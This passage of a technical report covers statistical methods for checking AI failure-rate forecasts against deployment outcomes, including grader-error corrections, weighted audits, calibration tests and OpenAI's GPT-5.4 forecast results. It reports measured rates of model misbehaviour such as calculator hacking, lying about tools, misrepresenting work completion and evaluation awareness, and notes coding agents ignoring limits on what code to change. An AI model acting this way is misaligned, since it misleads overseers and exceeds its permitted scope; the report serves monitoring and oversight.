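A perfect score on a small set is even less informative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used an AI model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, and reviewers found no false positives among 27 true negatives. The estimated specificity was therefore 1, but a false-positive rate of 10% would produce no false positives in 27 cases about 6% of the time. The study accounts for this uncertainty by drawing specificity from a range of plausible values when it calculates its intervals.

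Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few rates, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. For six chatbots, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals of that width may be good enough to compare chatbots, but they are far too wide to measure failures that occur a few times in 1,000 outputs.

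The choice of which outputs to label also affects the width. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels:

*m*₀ ÷ *m*₁ ≈ (1/*f* − 1) × √[(1 − *Sp*) ÷ (1 − *Se*)]

In the first case, the rule requires about 12 labelled non-failures for every labelled failure. Finding enough failures to label is difficult, since a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only about four.

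### Auditing unflagged outputs

Many operators have people review only the outputs that the grader flags. These reviewers can find false alarms, but they never see a missed failure, so they can't estimate the grader's sensitivity. To estimate it, they also have to review some unflagged outputs. They can keep the number of reviews manageable by drawing a weighted random sample that favors suspicious outputs, then correcting the estimate for the imbalance.

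In the table below, the grader gives each output a risk score as well as a flag. Reviewers check every flagged output, half of the unflagged outputs with borderline scores, and 1 in 100 of the rest. Each failure they find is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so it counts as 1 failure in the first group, 2 in the second, and 100 in the third.

| Group | Outputs | Checked | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
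|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Unflagged, borderline score | 1,700 | 850 | 2 | 34 | 68 |
| Unflagged, low score | 98,000 | 980 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,130 | | 285 | 418 |

The audit gives an estimated sensitivity of 250 ÷ 418, or 0.60, and a specificity of about 0.9995. It found 285 failures in 2,130 checks, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have contained about nine. The estimate is weakest in the low-score group, where each failure found adds 100 to the total, so extra checks are most valuable there. The total would have been 318 if the reviewers had happened to find no failures in that group, and 518 if they had found two.

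The sample for *Counting the Uncounted* follows the same principle. Reviewers would have spent most of their time on obvious cases in a simple random sample, so the study sampled most heavily where the model's stated probability was between 0.30 and 0.95. It took 100 cases from above that range and 25 from below it. The one missed pregnancy reviewers found had a weight of 4.9.

At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score from another model. Dobi and colleagues stress that they never use the score as a label. They also give every item some chance of selection, because an audit can't find failures in a group it never samples. Pinterest estimates the grader's error rates from outputs sampled the same way, since graders may make more mistakes on risky or widely viewed items than on a convenient test set.

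*PinSieve* (2026) applies this weighting to a system that sorts content by quality. People label most of the items that the system escalates, but they see automatically passed items only through an audit. The miss rate is the weighted number of failures among passed items divided by the weighted number of failures among all labelled items. In the table, that is 168 ÷ 418, or 40%.

*PinSieve* also describes limiting extreme weights, which makes estimates more stable but can hide missed failures. If the operator in the table capped weights at 20, the one low-score failure would count as 20 instead of 100, and the total would fall from 418 to 338.

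The reviewers also make mistakes, and they tend to miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) studied this effect on a platform where people label medical images. Blasts, a type of immature blood cell, made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The study varied how common blasts were among the images used to give labellers feedback, and whether labellers gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability. It recommends adjusting the mix of feedback cases, asking for probabilities, and recalibrating the answers. One failure in 980 checks is much rarer than one blast in five images, so reviewers in an audit may well miss a larger share. Treating their labels as the truth would then make the corrected rate too low.

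### Combining human and automatic labels

If people label a random sample of outputs, the developer could estimate the failure rate from those labels alone. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) improves that estimate by also using the grader's labels on all the other outputs.

Suppose the grader flags 300 of 100,000 outputs. People label another 20,000 outputs, drawn at random from the same traffic, and find 88 failures, or 440 per 100,000. The grader flags 66 of those 20,000, or 330 per 100,000, so its rate in the sample is 110 per 100,000 too low. Adding 110 to its rate on the larger set gives an estimate of 410 per 100,000. This is lower than the human-only figure of 440 because the grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of the larger set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more failures than usual.

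A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged share elsewhere − flagged share in sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the value of λ that minimizes the variance. It also proves that ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when people label a random subset of the outputs.

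The table applies their formulas to the two graders from the earlier example and shows how much the grader's quality matters. It gives each method's variance relative to using the same number of human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of automatic labels. Lower is better.

| Method | Specificity 0.9995 | Specificity 0.998 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.0 | 4.0 |
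| PPI | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With the more specific grader, PPI halves the variance, as doubling the number of human labels would. With the other grader, PPI and the Rogan–Gladen correction do worse than ignoring the grader, and even PPI++ gains only 20%. Lee and colleagues likewise tested seven AI judges with the Rogan–Gladen correction. None beat human labels alone on chatbot comparisons, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

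Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased when the human labels come from a different mix of outputs, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Calibration sets often have this mismatch because they contain extra failures or date from before release, when the failure rate was different. Developers should therefore use PPI++ if they can label a fresh random sample, and the Rogan–Gladen correction if they have only an older set or one with extra failures.

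### Using the same grader before and after release

Running the same frozen grader before and after release, as OpenAI did, doesn't guarantee a correct O/E. The O/E is correct if false alarms are negligible and the grader's sensitivity doesn't change, because the flagged share is then the sensitivity times the true rate, and the sensitivity cancels out. For example, suppose the true rate is 167 failures per 100,000 in simulation and 333 in use. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.60 flags 100 and then 200, which gives the correct O/E of 2. The absolute rate is still too low, because the developer would report 200 failures per 100,000 when there were 333.

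If the new model's failures are harder to spot in real use and the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the grader flags 100 per 100,000 in both periods, and the O/E is 1 even though failures have doubled. False alarms also pull the ratio towards 1. If sensitivity stays at 0.60 and there are 50 false alarms per 100,000 in both periods, the counts are 150 and 250, and the O/E is 1.7 instead of 2.

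A grader's accuracy can vary a great deal depending on which model's answers it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured accuracy with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction. A J of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 when it judged answers from Gemma 3. On mathematics questions, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64.

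Using one model's error rates to correct another's score can be worse than not correcting it, because a low J magnifies any mismatch between their error rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected scores ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. He recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. Even then, a small remaining bias can determine which of two nearly tied models ranks first. For a developer checking a forecast, this means auditing a sample from each of the simulation and real use instead of assuming that the grader performs equally well on both.

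### Failures that surface late

Some failures take time to discover. A bug written by a coding agent may cause no trouble for weeks, and Rao and colleagues note that some effects of AI agents may be delayed and spread across many people. If the developer compares the failures known so far with the total expected eventually, the O/E will be too low. The developer can correct this by reducing the expected count to the share that should have been discovered by now.

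Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks a week and the developer expects 10 failures per week. In the past, the developer has learned of 40% of failures within a week, 80% within two, and all of them within three.

| Age of tasks | Expected in the end | Expected by now | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Two weeks | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| One week | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | 33 |

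The correct O/E is 33 divided by 22, or 1.5. Dividing by 30 instead gives 1.1, an excess small enough to look like chance. Epidemiologists make a similar adjustment, called nowcasting, when they estimate current infections from incomplete reports.

Correcting for reporting delays works only if the pattern of delays is stable. If users start reporting bugs faster, more failures will be known early and the failure rate will seem to rise. The delays can also be very long. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days between an incident and its report in news-based records of autonomous-vehicle incidents. Operators can monitor inputs and other early signals while they wait, but these can't replace the missing outcomes.

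### Failures that someone prevented

A correct prediction can look wrong when the warning leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses TREWS, a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. When TREWS gives a warning, doctors tend to order antibiotics sooner, so some of the patients it correctly identified never develop septic shock. If the hospital counts these as wrong predictions, the system will seem to overestimate risk.

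The same thing happens when an operator reviews an AI system's riskiest work before it takes effect. Suppose a coding agent's risk model assigns a 20% chance of failure to 1,000 tasks and a 1% chance to another 9,000, so the expected count is 290. The true risks are 1.5 times as high, at 30% and 1.5%. Reviewers check 800 of the high-risk tasks and prevent every failure in them. The other 200 high-risk tasks produce 60 failures and the low-risk tasks produce 135, or 195 in total. The O/E is 195 ÷ 290, or 0.67, even though the predictions were much too low.

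Counting only the tasks that nobody reviewed fixes this, provided the expected count covers the same tasks. The expected count is 40 for the high-risk tasks and 90 for the low-risk ones, or 130 in total. Dividing the 195 observed failures by 130 gives the correct O/E of 1.5. Feng and colleagues show that this approach is valid if, among cases with the same predicted risk, the decision to intervene is unrelated to the case's true likelihood of failure. They warn against using overall measures such as the error rate, because the cases without intervention are mostly low-risk.

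Reviewers often have information that the risk model lacks. If they pick out the most dangerous tasks, the 200 tasks they leave alone might have a true risk of only 10%, and the O/E for unreviewed tasks would be 155 ÷ 130, or 1.2. Feng and colleagues prove that such a comparison can still detect changes in risk if the difference between the untreated cases and all cases with the same predicted risk stays constant over time, but the O/E itself would still be wrong.

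That condition can easily fail because people's trust in warnings changes. Feng and colleagues also simulated over-trust and warn that it may delay detection of a worsening model. If reviewers step in on nearly every high-risk task, hardly any are left for checking whether the predictions were right. An operator should at least log every warning and what people did about it. Where a failure would do little harm, the operator would get an unbiased comparison by not acting on a small random share of warnings.

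### Failures that nobody reported

Outsiders usually have to rely on public reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that an incident count combines the failure rate, the amount of use, and the chance that someone reports a failure. Reported harms could double simply because deployment doubled, as Santoro (2026) notes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. Even with the right denominator, the share of failures reported is usually unknown. For example, a system might be expected to fail 10 times but actually fail 20 times. If users report one failure in 20, there will be only one report, giving an O/E of 0.1 instead of 2.

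Reports are also a skewed sample. Rao and colleagues quote workshop participants who said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, that organisations have little incentive to report, and that mostly unhappy users answer pop-up surveys. On Pinterest, some people don't report prohibited content because they were looking for it. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the rates they measured by random sampling. An operator that audits a random sample can roughly estimate the reporting rate by checking how many of the failures it finds were also reported by users.

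Autonomous vehicles are among the few AI systems whose public incident counts can be checked against mandatory reports. California requires companies testing these vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents largely from news stories. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded 0 to 22 collisions a month.

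The monthly counts barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also used each source to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.062 on a scale where 1 is perfect. (The paper gives the period as 85 months, although its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.)

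Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the comparison. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, and the comparison put those months in a phase that never occurs in the state's records. The database also includes some vehicle incidents from outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, so the two sources don't cover quite the same events. Still, the difference is too large to treat the database's monthly counts as a measure of how often these vehicles crash.

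The mileage records make it possible to convert the database's incident counts into rates. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly count was roughly flat while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and it was calculated from the same news-based counts that tracked the state's collision reports poorly.

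## Testing whether failures exceed the prediction

To find out whether chance could explain 18 failures where the prediction implied 10, the developer assumes that the prediction is right and works out how often a count of 18 or more would then occur. Rare, independent failures follow a Poisson distribution, so for *O* observed and *E* expected failures:

p = P(X ≥ *O*) = 1 − Σ e^(−*E*) *E*^k ÷ k!, summing over k from 0 to *O* − 1

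Here p is 0.014, so if the prediction were correct, a count this high would occur in about one batch in 70. The spreadsheet formula 1−POISSON.DIST(17,10,TRUE) gives this value. The test is one-sided because only an excess is evidence of underestimation. A binomial distribution with 10,000 exposures and a failure probability of 0.001 gives almost the same answer. The two differ noticeably only when failures are common, in which case the binomial is the right choice.

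The p-value doesn't show how large the excess is, so the developer also needs an interval for the ratio of observed to expected failures (O/E). The exact 95% limits come from the chi-squared distribution, with the degrees of freedom in brackets:

lower = χ²₀.₀₂₅(2*O*) ÷ 2*E*, upper = χ²₀.₉₇₅(2*O* + 2) ÷ 2*E*

| Observed | Expected | O/E | 95% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.26 |
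| 18 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.07 to 2.84 | 0.014 |
| 180 | 100 | 1.8 | 1.55 to 2.08 | below 0.000001 |

With 18 failures, the developer can be fairly confident that the prediction was too low, but the true rate could be anywhere from slightly above the prediction to nearly three times as high.

These calculations assume that failures are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose every failure comes in a pair, because a user who gets a bad answer asks again and gets the same one. There are then 9 independent incidents where 5 were expected, and p rises to 0.068. The developer can instead count the users or conversations that had at least one failure, provided the prediction uses the same unit, or resample users at random many times, keeping each user's data together, to see how much the total varies.

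The Poisson interval is also too narrow for a count that the developer has corrected for grader errors, so the developer should use the interval from the correction instead. In the earlier example, the corrected rate was 417 failures per 100,000, with an interval from about 300 to 530. A prediction of 200 would therefore be too low, but a prediction of 350 could be right.

### When the prediction came from a sample

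The Poisson test treats the prediction as exact. If "1 in 1,000" came from 10 failures in 10,000 test uses, the right comparison is between two counts. If the failure rate was the same in testing and in use, each failure is equally likely to fall on any exposure. The number that fall in real use then follows a binomial distribution, with a probability equal to real use's share of all exposures:

share = exposures in use ÷ (exposures in use + exposures in testing)

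There were 28 failures in total, and half would be expected in real use if the two rates were equal. In that case, the probability that 18 or more would fall in real use is 0.092, compared with 0.014 when the prediction was treated as exact. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.8 to 4.4. If the prediction had come from 1,000 failures in a million test uses, this probability would be about 0.015, almost the same as for an exact prediction.

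More data from real use can't make up for a small test. Even if the developer knew the real rate was exactly 1.8 per 1,000, a test of 10,000 uses would show 10 or fewer failures about 3% of the time.

OpenAI makes this kind of comparison in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses Fisher's exact test to compare a simulated deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5. For rare failures, Fisher's test is nearly the same as the test above. Comparing two simulations cancels any bias that affects both equally. Two categories changed significantly: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

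OpenAI used a two-sided significance level of 0.1 and made no correction for testing several categories. If nothing had changed, that standard would produce, on average, up to one false alarm for every ten categories. This is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but anyone claiming that a particular prediction was too low should divide the significance level by the number of categories tested.

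The same system card shows how far apart two measured rates would fall if the true rates were equal. An approximate version of its 90% limit, for two equally large samples containing *K*₁ and *K*₂ failures, is:

largest factor expected from noise = exp[1.645 × √(1/*K*₁ + 1/*K*₂)]

With 10 failures in each sample the factor is 2.1, with 100 it is 1.26, and with 1,000 it is 1.08. A gap smaller than this factor is weak evidence that the two rates agree. With 10 failures in each sample, a prediction that was half the true rate would often pass the test.

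### Setting a tolerance

With enough data, almost every prediction fails the test. Suppose the developer predicts 1 failure per 1,000 uses and the true rate is 1.02 per 1,000. After 100 million uses, there would be about 102,000 failures instead of the predicted 100,000. If the prediction were right, the probability of an excess this large would be less than one in a billion, but a 2% excess would change few decisions.

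The remedy is to decide beforehand how large an excess matters. If the developer sets a tolerance of 1.25, the prediction is too low when the whole interval for O/E is above 1.25, and good enough when the whole interval is below it. When the interval includes 1.25, the data are insufficient to tell which is true.

| Observed | Expected | 95% interval for O/E | Result with a tolerance of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
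| 102,000 | 100,000 | 1.01 to 1.03 | Good enough |
| 180 | 100 | 1.55 to 2.08 | Too low |
| 18 | 10 | 1.07 to 2.84 | Undecided |

For the last row, the developer can also run the one-sided test with the expected count raised to 12.5, which gives a p-value of 0.084. Medical statisticians have applied the same idea to case-by-case predictions. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) cites a test by Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow that checks whether a model's error exceeds a threshold that stays fixed as the sample grows.

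The right tolerance depends on what the prediction is for. Williams and colleagues say they care most about multiplicative errors large enough to change the harm expected from a category. But a ratio alone can mislead. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, extremism had an O/E of 3.5, or 3.3 additional failures per 100,000 turns. Lying about tools had an O/E of only 1.04, but 8.6 additional failures per 100,000. Which error matters more depends on how serious each failure is, so a developer should set the tolerance separately for each category and may want to limit both the ratio and the number of additional failures.

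Choosing the tolerance after the comparison makes the decision hard for others to check. OpenAI judged that the predicted 40% rise in sexual content did not materially change GPT-5.6 Sol's risk, because the rate was still low. That judgment may well be right, but it would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published a limit beforehand.

The tolerance also determines how much data the developer should collect. At a 5% significance level, a test of whether O/E is above 1 has about an 80% chance of detecting a true O/E of 2 when roughly 10 failures are expected. Detecting a true O/E of 1.5 with the same probability takes about 30 expected failures, and detecting 1.2 takes about 170.

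### When every case has its own probability

If a system gives each task its own failure probability *p*, the variance of the count is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), and the excess in standard deviations is:

z = (*O* − *E*) ÷ √Σ*p*(1 − *p*)

The variance is always slightly smaller than the expected count, so using the Poisson test instead is a little cautious. Both tests check only the total number of failures. The following example, for a coding agent that completed 10,000 tasks, shows what the total can hide.

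| Predicted failure probability | Tasks | Expected | Observed | O/E | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 40 | 80 | 2.0 | +6.3 |
| 4% | 1,500 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | −4.5 |
| All tasks | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 0 |

The overall O/E is exactly 1, but the 8,000 tasks that looked safest had 80 failures, twice as many as predicted. If the operator has people review only the riskier tasks, the reviewers will miss all 80.

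#### The calibration intercept and slope

Two numbers from a logistic regression summarise this kind of error. The regression relates the outcomes to the log-odds of the predictions, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]:

log-odds of failure = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the prediction

The *calibration intercept* is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1, and it is 0 when predictions are right on average. When failures are rare, e^*a* is close to O/E, so an O/E of 1.8 gives an intercept of about 0.59. The *calibration slope* is the value of *b* when the regression estimates both *a* and *b*, and it should be 1. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high predictions too high and low ones too low. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

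The coding agent has an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 0.67. A developer who looked only at the intercept, or only at the overall O/E, would miss the problem.

In a medical example from Van Calster and colleagues, researchers built a model to predict obstructed coronary arteries using 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the condition. They then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck despite the higher rate of disease. The intercept was −1.04, which means that the odds of disease were on average about a third of what the model predicted, and the slope was 0.63. A higher event rate in a new population doesn't prove that the predictions are too low, because the predicted risks may have risen even more.

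Predictions can be poor even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1, because errors in the middle of the range can offset each other. A calibration curve, which plots the observed failure rate against the predicted one, can show such errors. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for plotting this curve, and consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope when there is less data. If a system fails once per 1,000 uses, collecting 200 failures takes about 200,000 uses.

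#### Tests within risk groups

Each z in the coding agent table is a test of one group's prediction. If the predictions were fixed before the outcomes occurred and are correct, each z should roughly follow a standard normal distribution. A developer who checks ten groups for underestimates and accepts a 5% overall risk of a false alarm would flag any group with a z above about 2.6.

The best-known test of this kind, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, usually sorts cases into ten groups by predicted risk and adds up the squares of the z values. Van Calster and colleagues recommend against using it to assess calibration. It has low power, the grouping is artificial, and squaring removes the sign, so the result doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. The result can also depend on the number of groups, as Ebrahim found with records from 70,000 hospital patients. Looking at each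 group's O/E and z avoids most of these problems and takes no extra work.

Ebrahim proposes a test called EDGE, which checks the group z values for a few smooth patterns, such as a tilt or a bend, instead of for any pattern. In simulations, it was somewhat more powerful than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It was also less sensitive to data errors than an established test by Stukel, which uses each record separately. When one record in 1,000 had a corrupted value, Stukel's test raised false alarms 12% of the time instead of 5%. With ten corrupted records, Stukel's test raised false alarms 63% of the time, compared with 9.7% for EDGE.

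Suppose an error in an AI system's logs records a failed task's predicted probability as 0.0001 instead of 0.1. On its own, that failure is about 100 standard deviations from what was expected, but it raises z for the low-risk group of 8,000 tasks by only about 0.16. Ebrahim found that a few bad records could also make Cox's recalibration test, which checks the intercept and slope together, raise too many false alarms. The evidence for EDGE so far comes from the person who proposed it, but the warning about bad records applies whichever test a developer uses. Before concluding that a slope is wrong, someone should look at the failures with the lowest predicted probabilities.

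Grouping tasks by predicted risk can miss errors that cancel out within a group. Suppose 150 of the coding agent's 1,500 medium-risk tasks involved changing a database, and 24 of them failed when 6 failures were expected. The other 1,350 tasks had 36 failures when 54 were expected. The group's O/E is 1, but the O/E for database changes is 4. The developer should also compare predictions and outcomes by type of task, user and product feature, and should choose these categories in advance, because a search through hundreds of categories after the fact will nearly always find some that look bad by chance.

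### How the GPT-5.4 forecasts compared with the outcomes

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 offer a rare chance to apply these tests to a widely used AI system. The table shows the predicted and observed rates per 100,000 assistant turns that Williams and colleagues published, along with the rates for GPT-5.2, the previous model. The O/E column was calculated from those rates for this report.

| Category | Predicted | Observed | O/E | GPT-5.2 |
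|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 11.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 267.7 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 | 49.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 56.0 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
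| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 88.7 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 65.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.95 | 13.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.92 | 256.0 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 10.3 |
| Confirmation hacking | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 | 45.0 |
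| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 | 244.0 |
| Claims background work | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 5.1 |

The forecast was too low in 12 categories, too high in seven, and exactly right in one. The sum of the observed rates divided by the sum of the predicted rates is 1.18, which mostly reflects the few most common categories. The geometric mean of the 20 observed-to-predicted ratios, which gives every category equal weight, is 1.48. It falls to 1.29 if the calculator hacking category is excluded.

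A sign test can check whether chance would explain 12 of the 19 misses being too low. If each miss were equally likely to be low or high, 12 or more would be low about 18% of the time (p = 0.18), so the forecasts as a whole were not clearly biased towards underestimation. The disallowed-content categories look worse, with eight forecasts too low, two too high and an O/E of 1.41, but this evidence is weaker because the categories were singled out after seeing the results.

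These totals are rough because the categories overlap, so the summed rates may count some turns more than once. An invented search result, for example, could count as both a fabricated fact and a lie about tools, and OpenAI has since merged its harassment and hate tests because they overlapped. The sign test also assumes that forecast errors are independent, but all 20 forecasts came from the same simulation, so one flaw in it could bias many of them in the same direction.

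Individual categories give clearer results. Because the forecasts came from a sample, the right test compares two counts, the simulated cases and the real ones. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 sampled GPT-5.2 conversations, it produced about 73 cases of harassment, against about 444 in 700,000 real turns. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance is below 0.0001. Mental health had nearly the same O/E, but with only about 6 simulated cases and 36 real ones, its p-value is about 0.15.

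Five of the 12 excesses clearly pass a significance threshold of 0.0025 (5% divided by 20 categories): calculator hacking, emotional reliance, fabricated facts, claims of real-world experience and harassment. Hate is borderline. The forecast for concealed uncertainty was too high by more than chance would explain.

The prediction was by far the least accurate for calculator hacking. The simulation contained only about three cases, while GPT-5.4 did it roughly once in every 2,800 real turns. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction would have given 11.0 per 100,000, which is still too low but much closer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

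#### Correlation and direction

Across the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The predictions therefore distinguish common failures from rare ones, but the rates themselves could still be wrong, because halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. It limits the method to failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages.

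The simulation was better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. When the rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. In the disallowed-content categories that also had test-suite scores, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while the test suite was right in seven. Three of the test suite's six errors were for extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the test suite seven.

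A forecast can correctly predict that a failure rate will rise and still underestimate the rate. In the hate category, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

#### The comparison with no change

The simulation's forecasts did not do better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.75 (geometric mean), compared with 1.80 for the assumption of no change.

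Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which favours the simpler forecast of no change. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The 8 of 11 result is limited support for the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. For now, a developer with a reliable rate for the previous model should report it alongside any new forecast, as a minimum standard for the forecast to beat.

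### Finding the cause of an excess

Williams and colleagues used their re-run of GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations to split the forecast error into two factors:

observed ÷ forecast = (observed ÷ re-run) × (re-run ÷ forecast)

The first factor measures the difference between the simulated environment and the live product. The second keeps the model and environment the same, so it measures the change in conversations.

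With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 20.7, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The likely cause is that OpenAI generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, which it has since changed. This is easier to correct than a shift in users' behaviour, because a developer can fix its own software but can't know in advance what people will ask.

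Later system cards suggest that the environment has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported sometimes significant biases when GPT-5.4 re-ran its own conversations. By July 2026, OpenAI reported a median environment error of a factor of 1.2, with most errors small enough to be noise. But the software changes also meant that the new production rates couldn't be compared with the GPT-5.5 forecasts, so OpenAI couldn't fairly check those forecasts. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the old software until the outcomes are known.

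The same approach works for the assistant that failed 1.8 times as often as predicted. Suppose each run covers 100,000 uses.

| Run | Conversations | Environment | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Before release | Test | 100 |
| Re-run | After release | Test | 120 |
| Real use | After release | Live product | 180 |

The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 1.8. Each factor has its own sampling error. A rise from 100 to 120 failures could easily happen by chance (p = 0.10), but a rise from 120 to 180 would rarely happen by chance (p < 0.001), so the developer should look at the environment first.

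Both factors should be calculated even when the forecast looks accurate. If the re-run had produced 200 failures and real use 100, the O/E would be 1, but only because two twofold errors had cancelled out, which might not happen in the next forecast.

A developer investigating an excess can work through the possible causes in this order, starting with the cheapest to check:

1. Check the records. Confirm that the prediction and the count use the same exposure, dates and definition of failure, and compare every published rate with its source.
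2. Check the grader. Have people label samples of flagged and unflagged outputs from both testing and real use. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false positives for fabricated facts, possibly to a different extent for each model.
3. Check the environment. Run the deployed model on its own recent inputs in the test environment and compare the result with real use. The usual suspects are system prompts, tools, software versions and settings.
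4. Check the inputs. Compare that re-run with the original forecast. If the rate has risen, find out whether the mix of tasks has changed or whether particular tasks have become harder.
5. Read the failures. Sort them by what the user wanted and what the system did wrong.

Suppose long requests fail 2.5 times per 1,000 and short requests fail 0.5 times per 1,000. If long requests grow from 25% to 35% of all requests, the overall failure rate rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000, even though neither kind has become more likely to fail. Separate predictions for long and short requests would account for this change.

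OpenAI used the fifth step to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on employees' coding work. Both models continued the same conversations in the same simulated environment, so neither the inputs nor the environment could explain a difference. OpenAI sorted 86.4% of the flagged cases into groups. Much of the difference came from a few behaviors, such as treating existing work as the model's own, ignoring limits on what code to change, and acting when the user had only asked a question.

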